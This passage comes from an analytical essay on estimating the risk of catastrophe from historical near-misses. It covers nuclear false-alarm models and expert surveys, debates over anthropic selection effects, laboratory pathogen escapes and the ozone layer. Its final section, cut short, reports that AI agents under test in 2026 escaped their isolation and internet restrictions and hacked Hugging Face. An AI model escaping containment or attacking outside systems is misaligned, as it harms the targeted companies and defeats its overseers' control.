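The weakest part of their model is the probability that a leader who receives a convincing false alarm will fire. They know of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered firing, Yeltsin's in 1995. Because that case ended without a launch, the formula gives an average probability of one in three, mostly because of the starting assumption. They acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that the model omits many ways things could go wrong, and they advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to any one figure.

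The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If each country lowered its alert level half the time, and the other couldn't tell when, the median risk would fall to 0.5 per cent. These comparisons also depend on the model's assumptions, but many errors in the overall level of risk would affect all the options alike.

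Barrett and colleagues point out that their median is close to Hellman's later estimate of about 1 per cent a year for nuclear war from all causes. It is also close to Laplace's figure. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all three methods turn several decades without a nuclear war into an annual risk of around one divided by the number of years. Hellman calculates his rate of Cuban crises by dividing one crisis by 50 years, and Barrett and colleagues rely on a uniform starting assumption wherever they have no failures to count.

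People answering a survey can weigh everything they know. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people who had done very well in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among 401 members of the American public. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent.

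Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. The table gives the main estimates as annual risks. Bracketed ranges show the 90 per cent range for Barrett and colleagues and the middle half of the answers for the 2024 survey.

| Estimate | Event | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
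| 11 experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.7% |
| 79 experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.1% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.25% (0.05–1%) |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.05% (0.007–0.1%) |

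Much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different events. The 2005 survey counted terrorist bombs, and most respondents expected any attack to come from terrorists. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the answer options also pushed the survey's estimates up. The survey put the chance of an attack within ten years at 20 per cent. None happened, but that estimate implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

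Some disagreement remains even when the estimates are for the same event. In the 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 1.3 per cent chance that some country would detonate a nuclear weapon by 2030 in the mistaken belief that it was under attack. That is about 0.2 per cent a year, a quarter of the median that Barrett and colleagues calculated for the United States and Russia alone. The median superforecaster's figure was less than a tenth of the experts'.

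The superforecasters have the better record of prediction, but mainly on questions that resolved within one to six months. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to a rare event in the next 20 years. The survey is also not independent of the historical record, because respondents with low estimates often cited the absence of nuclear use since 1945, along with deterrence and better safety mechanisms. About half of the experts and 60 per cent of the superforecasters said that an accidental nuclear detonation before 2030 would lead them to raise their estimate of a catastrophe by 2045, while roughly 15 per cent said they would lower it because the accident might frighten governments into reducing the danger.

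Baum and colleagues, whose model covers more routes to war than any of these, declined to give a number. They rejected the simplest method, dividing the one nuclear war in history by the 72 years that nuclear weapons had then existed, for several reasons. The Second World War began before anyone had the bomb, and the country that used it had no retaliation to fear. The probability also changes with political circumstances, as it may have done during the Ukraine crisis of 2013 to 2015. Some near-misses might have become nuclear wars, and selection effects may make the record look safer than it was. They also could not use the near-misses instead without judging how close each one came to war.

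They were right that a single figure would mostly reflect whoever chose the inputs. But a government that decides how many missiles to keep on alert is acting on some view of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. A wide range with its assumptions stated is better than a vague phrase. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at the Bay of Pigs at 30 per cent and described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good.

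### Outcomes or conduct as evidence

Some of the disagreement is about which facts should count. In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris presents the disagreement as a dialogue between himself and an opponent who stands for many people he had talked to. They disagree about nuclear history partly because it affects how dangerous they expect advanced AI to be. Shlegeris's side tends to put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 40 to 80 per cent, and the other side at 1 to 10 per cent.

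Shlegeris looks at how people behaved, and sees many near-misses and governments that took obviously terrible risks, such as building Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system. His opponent distrusts such stories because people will always describe events as near-disasters. He prefers questions they could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons anyone would fire in anger over the next 50 years and how many people those weapons would kill. The answer to both was zero, and Shlegeris agrees that he would have lost money.

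He replies that he would not have lost badly. He might have put the chance that no nuclear weapon would be fired at 30 per cent, and things with a 30 per cent chance often happen. He adds that he would have won most of the bets on conduct, such as whether someone would build a doomsday machine or whether governments would take particular steps against accidental war. He suspects that he would have given many reckless acts a 30 per cent chance when his opponent would have given them only 5 per cent.

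One can score these bets in the same way as the 81 years without nuclear war. If Shlegeris's opponent gave a 90 per cent chance to no nuclear use, that outcome favours the opponent by three to one. Each reckless act that happened favours Shlegeris by six to one. Two such acts would favour Shlegeris by 36 to one if they were independent, which far outweighs the three to one against him.

But this counts only the acts that happened. Each reckless act that Shlegeris would have thought 30 per cent likely but that nobody committed is slight evidence for his opponent. Suppose the two had bet on ten such acts. If three happened, the results would favour Shlegeris by about 25 to one, but if only one happened, they would favour his opponent by more than two to one. Since nobody wrote down the ten bets in 1945, people who make the list today will naturally remember the acts that happened and forget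 the ones that didn't.

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, supplies part of the missing list in a comment on the dialogue. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles, and set up an international system of inspections. South Africa, Libya and several former Soviet republics gave up their weapons or programmes. Someone who bet every year against such agreements would have won in many years but not all, and Manheim doubts that Shlegeris could have offered good odds and still come out ahead. He concedes that it is hard to be fair about bets that nobody made at the time.

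His examples are evidence against the general claim that people are reckless with dangerous technology. They are weaker evidence against a high probability of escalation, because most of them limited the number of weapons or who had them, not how a commander would respond to a false alarm. Several of the agreements have also lapsed. Another commenter predicts this, arguing that people are good at forming groups to solve a problem but that those groups become less able to coordinate over time.

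It can also be hard to tell what was reckless. A third commenter, Donald Hobson, notes that under deterrence, a state benefits from seeming ready to fire at any moment while having no wish to do so. He suspects that enough sensible people were involved to manage this fairly well. Shlegeris's own example, Perimeter, is ambiguous because it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait when a warning was doubtful.

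The absence of nuclear war is relevant to the annual risk, but it is a single fact that barely distinguishes a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Someone who refuses to look at anything else will never learn which is right. The best argument for judging by nuclear use alone is that it is the only test that is clearly about what everyone cares about, since officials' conduct matters only so far as it makes war more likely. The most useful evidence about conduct therefore shows how many safeguards an incident got past, because this bears directly on the probability of escalation in a way that a general impression of carelessness does not.

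At the end of the dialogue, Shlegeris says that he cannot reconstruct his opponent's last argument. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher who mostly agrees with the opponent, supplies the argument in a comment. He says that the absence of really terrible failures so far implies that some filter makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what the filter is. Shlegeris says there is no particular reason why an accident at a bioweapons laboratory could not have been far worse. Shah answers that this only means Shlegeris doesn't know of a reason, and that there probably is one that people have yet to find. Shah would change his mind substantially if Covid-19 turned out to have come from a biosecurity failure, because the filter would then be weaker than he thought.

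A long record without disaster can be good evidence of safety even when nobody knows what prevents the disaster. A driver who has crossed an old bridge every day for years has good reason to think it will hold, without knowing any engineering. But the strength of the evidence depends on the number of crossings. Thousands of false alarms without a launch are good evidence that the early stages of the warning system filter out errors, which officers do by comparing one sensor with another. Only a handful of incidents have tested the last stages, when a leader or a captain believes that war may have begun. It is also impossible to check whether an unidentified filter is still there after the weapons, the leaders or the warning time have changed.

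Shah counts a failure as really terrible only if it kills a large share of humanity, and he notes that even the Second World War killed only about 2 per cent. He applies his claim mainly to accidents, because everyone wants to prevent an accident, whereas some people may want a war. Another commenter objects that selection effects could produce the same clean record without any filter. Apart from that objection, many of the worst nuclear near-misses do not fit Shah's distinction, because they were accidents in the middle of a conflict. When the Thule radar detected the Moon in 1960, everyone involved had an interest in finding the mistake. On 27 October 1962, the crew of B-59 and the Americans above it also had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear exchange, but each side was trying to make the other give way.

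## Whether survival distorts the survivors' evidence

Rohin Shah treats a clean record as evidence that some unknown filter prevents the worst disasters. But if a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back in 2026 would find 81 years without one, however high the annual risk had been. This would be a selection effect, a distortion of evidence that arises because some outcomes would leave fewer people, or none, to observe them.

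Less drastic selection effects are common. Anders Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* gives the example of Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied damaged aircraft in the Second World War. Wald advised the military to put armour where the returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this idea to disasters that can wipe out the observers. In its example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it.

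Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Eruptions occur on 500 of them, and intelligent life survives on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with observers, only 50 of which have had an eruption. If the observers pooled their geological records, they would put the chance of an eruption at about 9 per cent, when the true chance was 50 per cent.

In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a disaster in their past is

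*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

The true chance exceeds this share by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*) ÷ *Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore place "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly destroy humanity. They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. For example, we could not find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth in the last million years, because we would not exist if one had.

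They expect the effect to distort estimates of a hazard that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, if its frequency is quite uncertain and the estimates come mainly from records on Earth. Nearly all their examples are natural, such as asteroids and exploding stars.

Sandberg extends the argument to nuclear war with a model in which the world moves at random between levels of international tension, and the last level is a war that leaves no observers. In his model, the survivors' history contains too many moves away from war and too few towards it. To see why in a simpler case, suppose that half of 100 worlds have a severe crisis, and half of those crises end in a war that kills everyone. Only 25 of the 75 surviving worlds have had a crisis. Their historians would conclude that crises happen in a third of worlds and always end peacefully, when in fact crises happen in half of worlds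 and half of them end in war. Selection effects can therefore hide near-misses as well as wars.

Rafael Harth, commenting on Buck Shlegeris's dialogue, goes further after reading a list of nuclear near-misses. Harth finds it most plausible that nuclear war happened in most branches of a multiverse, and that we see peace because those branches have far fewer observers. But peace needs a special explanation only if it was improbable, and it may not have been. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* cites industrial studies that found between 50 and several thousand near-misses for every accident. If there were 100 nuclear near-misses for every war, the chance of getting through 59 without a war would be about 55 per cent, though factories may be a poor guide to nuclear crises.

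### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Whether survival weakens the evidence depends partly on what people may infer from their own existence. Philosophers have two main rules for this inference. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people will ever live, one if it lands heads and 100 if tails. You know this and find that you exist.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who actually exist. Somebody exists whichever way the coin lands, so your existence is no evidence about the result, and the probability of tails stays at 50 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who might have existed. Tails would create 100 of those 101 possible people, so its probability rises to about 99 per cent.

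Both rules have awkward consequences. The self-sampling assumption leads to the doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have been born so far, and a person picked at random from everyone who will ever live would be unlikely to come this early if trillions more were to follow. According to the argument, humanity therefore probably has only a few thousand years left. The self-indication assumption implies that we can be nearly certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains an enormous number of people.

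### Finnveden's example

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on the dialogue, used an example to show how much the rules can differ. He starts with an even chance that humans are competent at handling nuclear weapons. If they are, there is a 70 per cent chance that everyone survives, a 20 per cent chance that only 5 per cent of people survive, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does. If they are less competent, those chances are 10, 20 and 70 per cent. The figures for less competent humans come from another commenter, Pongo, and Finnveden thinks that extinction is much less likely. He assumes a finite multiverse in which all the outcomes happen somewhere, and counts only people alive in the current year.

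The table shows 100 worlds under each hypothesis, each of which had 100 people before any war.

| | Competent | Less competent |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds where everyone survives | 70 | 10 |
| Worlds where 5% survive | 20 | 20 |
| Worlds where nobody survives | 10 | 70 |
| People alive in undamaged worlds | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| People alive in damaged worlds | 100 | 100 |

We find ourselves in an undamaged world. Under the self-sampling assumption, the strength of this evidence depends on the share of living people who would find the same. That share is 98.6 per cent (7,000 of 7,100) if humans are competent and 90.9 per cent (1,000 of 1,100) if they are less so. Because the shares are so close, confidence in human competence rises only from 50 to 52 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of such people, which is 7,000 if humans are competent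 and 1,000 if they are less so. The odds are therefore seven to one, and confidence rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

Finnveden's arithmetic is correct. The two rules give different answers because the self-sampling assumption leaves out the worlds where everyone died, while the self-indication assumption counts them as lost chances to exist. An undamaged world is seven times as likely if humans are competent, and the self-indication assumption gives the same answer as updating on that ratio without considering selection effects, because the extra weight it gives to populous worlds exactly cancels the selection effect.

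The figure of 52 per cent also depends heavily on Finnveden's two assumptions. Pongo suggests treating only one world as real. Given that somebody survives in it, the chance that everyone does is seven in nine if humans are competent and one in three if they are not, so confidence in competence becomes 70 per cent. Finnveden also counts only people alive this year, which he himself considers arbitrary. If we count everyone who has ever lived, both columns gain the same large number of people from before the war, and the self-sampling assumption gives about 87 per cent. A very strong anthropic shadow therefore requires a particular view of who counts and which worlds exist, as well as the self-sampling assumption.

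### Wars that leave survivors

The distortion also shrinks if a nuclear war leaves many people alive. Sandberg expects a large war to kill hundreds of millions of people directly, then cause a "nuclear winter" that would prevent farming worldwide for nearly a decade. The winter could kill far more people, but some would survive and know what had happened.

The next table compares average annual risks of war of 0.1 and 5 per cent over 81 years. It keeps the self-sampling assumption and Finnveden's other assumptions, which favour a strong effect. By ordinary reasoning, going 81 years without war is 59 times as likely at the lower risk.

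| Share of people a war would kill | How many times as likely a living person is to find no past war at 0.1% as at 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53 |
| 50% | 31 |
| 95% | 4 |
| 100% | 1 |

Even if a war would kill half of humanity, the record would still be strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year. The record would be nearly useless only if almost nobody would survive. If the population recovered after an early war, the distortion would be even smaller.

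Shah makes a similar point about disasters in general. He says that no man-made disaster has ever killed a tenth of humanity, although nine-tenths would have survived to remember it. The Mongol conquests of the 13th century may be an exception, since high estimates of their death toll reach about a tenth, but no modern technology has caused a disaster on that scale. Shah also thinks that a nuclear or biological disaster of that size is much more likely than one that kills nearly everyone. If so, the absence of the smaller disaster is evidence about the risk of the larger one. He concedes that his argument is much weaker for all-or-nothing risks, which have no smaller version for anyone to survive.

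### Thomas's objection

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow doesn't weaken the evidence, even when a disaster would kill everyone. Thomas's reason is that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many periods in which a volcano could have ended all life there, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars and has studied Earth's history. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, Jill would have found out, but Jack would never have existed. Jill can clearly use Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about Earth. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more likely if fatal eruptions are common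 than if they are rare. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate of their rate as Jill.

Thomas accepts the calculation behind the factor of 5.5, but thinks Ćirković and colleagues draw the wrong conclusion from it. The calculation shows how few eruptions survivors should expect to find if the true chance is 50 per cent, but not what they should infer about that chance when they find few.

Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods and wonders whether the chance per period is one in two or one in 11. As before, life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. Given that life survived, finding just one eruption favours the higher chance by about four to one, which is the shadow effect. But life's survival through all 11 periods favours the lower chance by about 280 to one. Altogether, the evidence favours the lower chance, the one that matches the record, by about 72 to one.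 Thomas describes ignoring the evidence from survival itself as base-rate neglect.

He also explains why comparisons with ordinary survivorship bias can mislead. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are weak evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found such people whether or not it works. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Thomas says neither study is exactly like Jack's situation, so he relies on the comparison with Jill instead.

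Someone who holds the self-sampling assumption can reply that Jill should not reason in the ordinary way either, because eruptions on Earth change how many people exist. Thomas expects this to be controversial. He answers that ordinary reasoning about chances would then depend on how each event affects population size, so even an estimate of a coin's bias could change if the tosses affected how many people were later born. This is a good reason to trust ordinary reasoning over the self-sampling assumption, though it does not prove the assumption false.

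The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, offers an explanation for why "if you'd died, you wouldn't be here" sounds like such a good reply to a reckless person, even if Thomas is right. Someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident has some evidence that it is safe, but far too little to outweigh the strong reasons for thinking it dangerous. Dynomight holds that years without nuclear war should likewise lower our estimate of the risk, but only modestly.

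### Sandberg's estimate

Finnveden also cites Sandberg's claim that selection effects change the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two. Sandberg makes the claim on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He roughly estimates the risk at 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, based on 70 years without a nuclear war. Asked whether correcting for the anthropic shadow would double that estimate, he answers that the risk is "probably not even twice as high".

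Sandberg's argument is based on when the near-misses happened. If a war at the height of the Cold War would have killed everyone, most worlds that came close to war then would have no observers left, so survivors should find few near-misses from the years with the largest arsenals. Sandberg finds roughly the opposite and concludes that the selection effect is mild.

This is weak evidence because larger arsenals also put more bombers in the air and more crews on alert, which causes more incidents and could hide the kind of shortage Sandberg was looking for. He calls his own conclusion "a very weak update" and thinks such arguments are very likely to contain mistakes. He is also less reassuring in *Observer selection effects*, where he writes that nobody can be certain how large the bias is, because it depends on the probability of the final step to war, which cannot be learned from past records.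 In 2020 Finnveden doubted that anyone had written up the argument from near-misses. The factor of two is therefore an informed guess that Sandberg gave in an interview, although the calculations for wars with many survivors also suggest a modest effect.

### Where the effect matters

Selection effects matter most for disasters that would kill almost everyone, have no smaller versions, and can be studied only through evidence from our own past. The clearest example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Some physicists have argued that particle colliders cannot trigger it, because cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years and Earth is still here. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because if Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here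 to observe it.

Even here the practical difference can be small. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation as evidence instead of its survival. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the average time between disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that ordinary reasoning from the age of the universe gives at least 4.5 billion.

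Astronomers can check Earth's record of asteroid impacts against telescope surveys and, with more difficulty, craters on the Moon. For nuclear weapons, survival hardly affects much of the record. An accidental explosion of a single bomb, a nuclear terrorist attack or a small regional nuclear war would have left nearly everyone alive to report it, so their absence since 1945 counts almost in full as evidence of safety. Only the absence of a war that kills most of humanity could seriously mislead, and only someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption in a form like Finnveden's.

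Even that person could not conclude from the record that the risk is high. If survivors would find the same record whatever the risk, it supports neither a high estimate nor a low one. That person would have to rely on other evidence, such as how many safeguards failed in the near-misses that historians can examine.

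## Near-misses with pathogens, the ozone layer and AI agents

A complete history of nuclear near-misses would still cover only one technology. Knowing whether nuclear weapons are typical helps predict how people will handle the next dangerous technology. This section compares them with pathogens in laboratories, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the AI agents that attacked a company in July 2026.

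### The reference-class problem

Estimating a probability from past cases requires choosing a reference class, the set of cases that count as similar enough to learn from. The Victorian logician John Venn showed why this is hard. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so he cannot tell from the two statistics whether to go.

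Dangerous technologies are also a broad class, with many near-misses but few that could have killed a large share of humanity. Drollette's introduction to a near-miss issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists groups lost hydrogen bombs with the Fukushima reactor accident, the ozone hole, and navigation apps that sent drivers towards the Californian wildfires of 2017 because evacuation had emptied the roads.

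Under Laplace's rule, the estimated risk from a new technology depends heavily on which past technologies are counted. A catastrophe here means a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If the class contains only nuclear weapons, laboratory pathogens and ozone-destroying chemicals, none of which has caused a catastrophe so far, the rule gives the next technology a 1 in 5 chance of causing one. If the class contains 50 such technologies, including railways and pesticides, the chance is 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent.

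In a comment on Buck Shlegeris's dialogue, Rohin Shah suggests starting even lower, with a 0.1 per cent chance that an accident with any particular powerful technology directly causes human extinction, before considering anything specific to that technology. The arguments about AI raise his estimate to about 10 per cent, multiplying the odds by about 111. Reaching 50 per cent from the same start would require multiplying the odds by 999, and reaching 90 per cent by about 9,000. Shah therefore thinks that pessimists need far more evidence than a few stories of things going wrong. But someone who started at 1 in 5 would need to multiply the odds only by four to reach 50 per cent, so much of the disagreement comes from the reference class people start from.

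Another commenter, Vaniver, calls such arguments "reference class tennis", since each side can always answer with a class that suits it. Ben Pace, also commenting, suggests collecting cases that could have been major disasters and looking at how carefully people handled each. This is a better method than counting technologies, because the sewing machine's harmless history is not evidence about the danger of anthrax. It also lets us ask whether, in each case, the harm stayed limited because of design (safeguards people had built in beforehand), response (what they did once something had gone wrong) or circumstance (facts nobody had arranged for safety).

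### Anthrax, influenza and SARS

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of more than a million people. At least 66 people died. The government blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been that day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind, running south from the laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused these deaths. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who later emigrated, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery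 without replacing it.

The harm was limited mainly by circumstance, since the wind blew away from the city centre and anthrax almost never passes from one person to another. Doctors began giving antibiotics and vaccine about two weeks after the release, which may have prevented some late cases, but the government was hiding the cause from them.

The influenza strain of 1977 spread much further. It appeared in northern China and then in the Soviet Union. Influenza viruses change continually, but this one was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, so somebody had almost certainly kept it in a freezer. The World Health Organization (WHO) initially ruled out a laboratory accident because the laboratories said they had not kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. The virologist Peter Palese later passed on a Chinese colleague's account that the virus came from a vaccine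 trial on several thousand military recruits. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and also favoured a vaccine trial or vaccine production gone wrong, while considering a weapon unlikely. The strain turned up in several Chinese cities at almost the same time, which fits a trial better than a single infected technician, and a swine flu scare in 1976 had given governments a reason to work on vaccines of this type. Nobody has published records of such a trial, so a laboratory accident remains possible.

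No response stopped the 1977 virus, which circulated until 2009. An often-repeated estimate of 700,000 deaths is hard to check because another influenza strain was spreading at the same time. The 1977 virus was mild mainly because most people over their mid-twenties had caught related strains before 1957 and were still immune. If it came from a vaccine trial, the outbreak resembles Scott Sagan's nuclear examples, in which a safety measure caused the accident.

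Response mattered far more with SARS. The disease infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800 before health authorities contained it in July 2003. Over the next ten months, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught it in their laboratories. The Singapore researcher, a student, was working on a different virus and did not know that SARS had contaminated his samples. The Taipei researcher had cleaned up a spill and travelled to a conference before doctors diagnosed him. Neither infected anyone else. Two researchers in Beijing caught the virus in separate incidents. One infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. The authorities isolated or monitored nearly 1,000 people, and the outbreak ended at nine cases.

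Isolation works well against SARS because patients infect others mainly after they become seriously ill. Suppose each patient would infect three people without intervention, and isolation prevents 80 per cent of the infections that would occur after symptoms start. If all infections occur after symptoms start, each patient infects 0.6 others and the outbreak dies out. If 40 per cent occur before symptoms, each patient infects about 1.6 others and the outbreak grows, even though doctors isolate patients just as well. The response in Beijing was good, but it would have failed against a virus that spread the way Covid-19 does.

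### Whether people take more care when more is at stake

Shlegeris's opponent concedes that people mishandle many small problems but expects them to do better when the stakes are very high. Shlegeris sees no reason to believe this, and does not think they did noticeably better with nuclear weapons. Vaniver illustrates each view with an analogy. In Shlegeris's view, people are like a toddler who doesn't know what to avoid, so the toddler's injuries depend on how dangerous the room is. In the opponent's view, they are like a householder who may leave several small fires burning because they would be expensive to put out, but still runs to put out a large one.

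If the higher-stakes claim is right, laboratories should be more careful with pathogens that could start a pandemic than with others. The SARS infections count against this, because the virus escaped in three cities even though everyone in those laboratories had just seen schools and airports close because of it. But the response in Beijing, where officials traced hundreds of contacts for nine cases, fits the claim rather well. The high stakes seem to have improved the response more than they improved routine precautions, perhaps because people are more aware of the danger during an outbreak than on an ordinary working day.

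Smallpox also gives mixed evidence. In 1978, after the disease had disappeared in nature, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught it from a laboratory near her workplace and died. Over the following years, laboratories around the world coordinated to reduce the danger, destroying their samples or handing them over until only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially held any. Yet according to Alibek, the Soviet Union was meanwhile producing smallpox as a weapon by the tonne. An outbreak at Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, had infected ten people and killed three in 1971, and a former Soviet health official later blamed an open-air weapons test. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington, and two still contained live virus.

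So high stakes can make people more careful, but only if they notice the danger and want to avoid it. People don't notice the danger in a forgotten freezer, and the people running a weapons programme don't want to avoid the danger they create. Dagon, another commenter on the dialogue, doubts that people scale their efforts to the danger at all. Dagon thinks humanity is astonishingly good at coordination, as any factory product shows, but has no mechanism for giving the largest risks their proper weight.

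Shlegeris overstates when he says that accidental releases from state weapons programmes have killed thousands of people. Sverdlovsk accounts for fewer than 100 confirmed deaths. Japanese prisoners reported that about 1,700 Japanese soldiers died in 1942 after entering a part of China that their own army had contaminated, but that was on a battlefield. The total would clearly reach the thousands only if it included the 1977 influenza, which most researchers do not attribute to a weapons programme. One commenter cites the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, which the FBI traced to a US army laboratory, but they are weak evidence about accidents because someone sent them deliberately.

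None of these incidents was very bad by Shah's standard, the death of a large share of humanity. But that standard excludes nearly all the evidence that could test the higher-stakes claim. People can still observe how often the most dangerous pathogens escape, and that record gives little sign that higher stakes reliably prevent escapes. Catastrophe requires a pathogen that spreads easily, kills many people and is hard to isolate. No known laboratory escape has combined all three, and human care is only part of the reason.

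### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They expected a gradual loss, but the actual loss over Antarctica was far more abrupt. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. A NASA satellite had measured the same drop, but NASA's software had marked the very low values as possible errors, and the agency's scientists were still checking them.

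In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before researchers were certain that CFCs caused the hole. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996, and every country eventually joined the protocol. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, whom Drollette quotes, says that without the ban there would have been a hole over nearly the whole planet by 2050, "one giant doughnut hole—with no doughnut". In 2009 a NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated continued growth in CFCs and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

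The ozone layer is the best case outside nuclear weapons for the view that near-misses show safety. Scientists gave a warning, instruments confirmed the problem, governments acted, and the measures worked. The monitoring still works. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Luck still played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that bromine is almost 100 times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is bound in harmless compounds, and it does its worst damage only where ice clouds form in the polar cold. Bromine's compounds break up much more easily. If industry had used bromine compounds in its refrigerators and spray cans, Crutzen argued, there would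 have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky", because nobody before 1974 had thought about what either element would do in the atmosphere.

Nobody deliberately avoided the danger that bromine compounds would have posed to the ozone layer. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, who developed chlorine-based CFCs from 1928, chose them because they did not burn or poison people, and could not have known about the ozone chemistry. But chlorine was probably always the likelier choice, because seawater contains almost 300 times as much chlorine as bromine, so bromine was likely to be too expensive for spray cans. Industry did use bromine compounds in fire extinguishers, in much smaller amounts. Relying on the price of a raw material for protection is still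 alarming, because the next widely used chemical may be both cheap and destructive.

Circumstances also made the response easier. The damage built up over decades, which left time for 13 years of research and argument between the first warning and the treaty. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Climate change has had none of these advantages to the same degree. In the dialogue, Shlegeris cites it as a coordination failure, and his opponent answers that it will only make the world a few per cent worse off. The difference in cost explains the two outcomes better than the difference in stakes, since giving up fossil fuels costs much more than giving up CFCs did.

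### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and the activity inside Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days.

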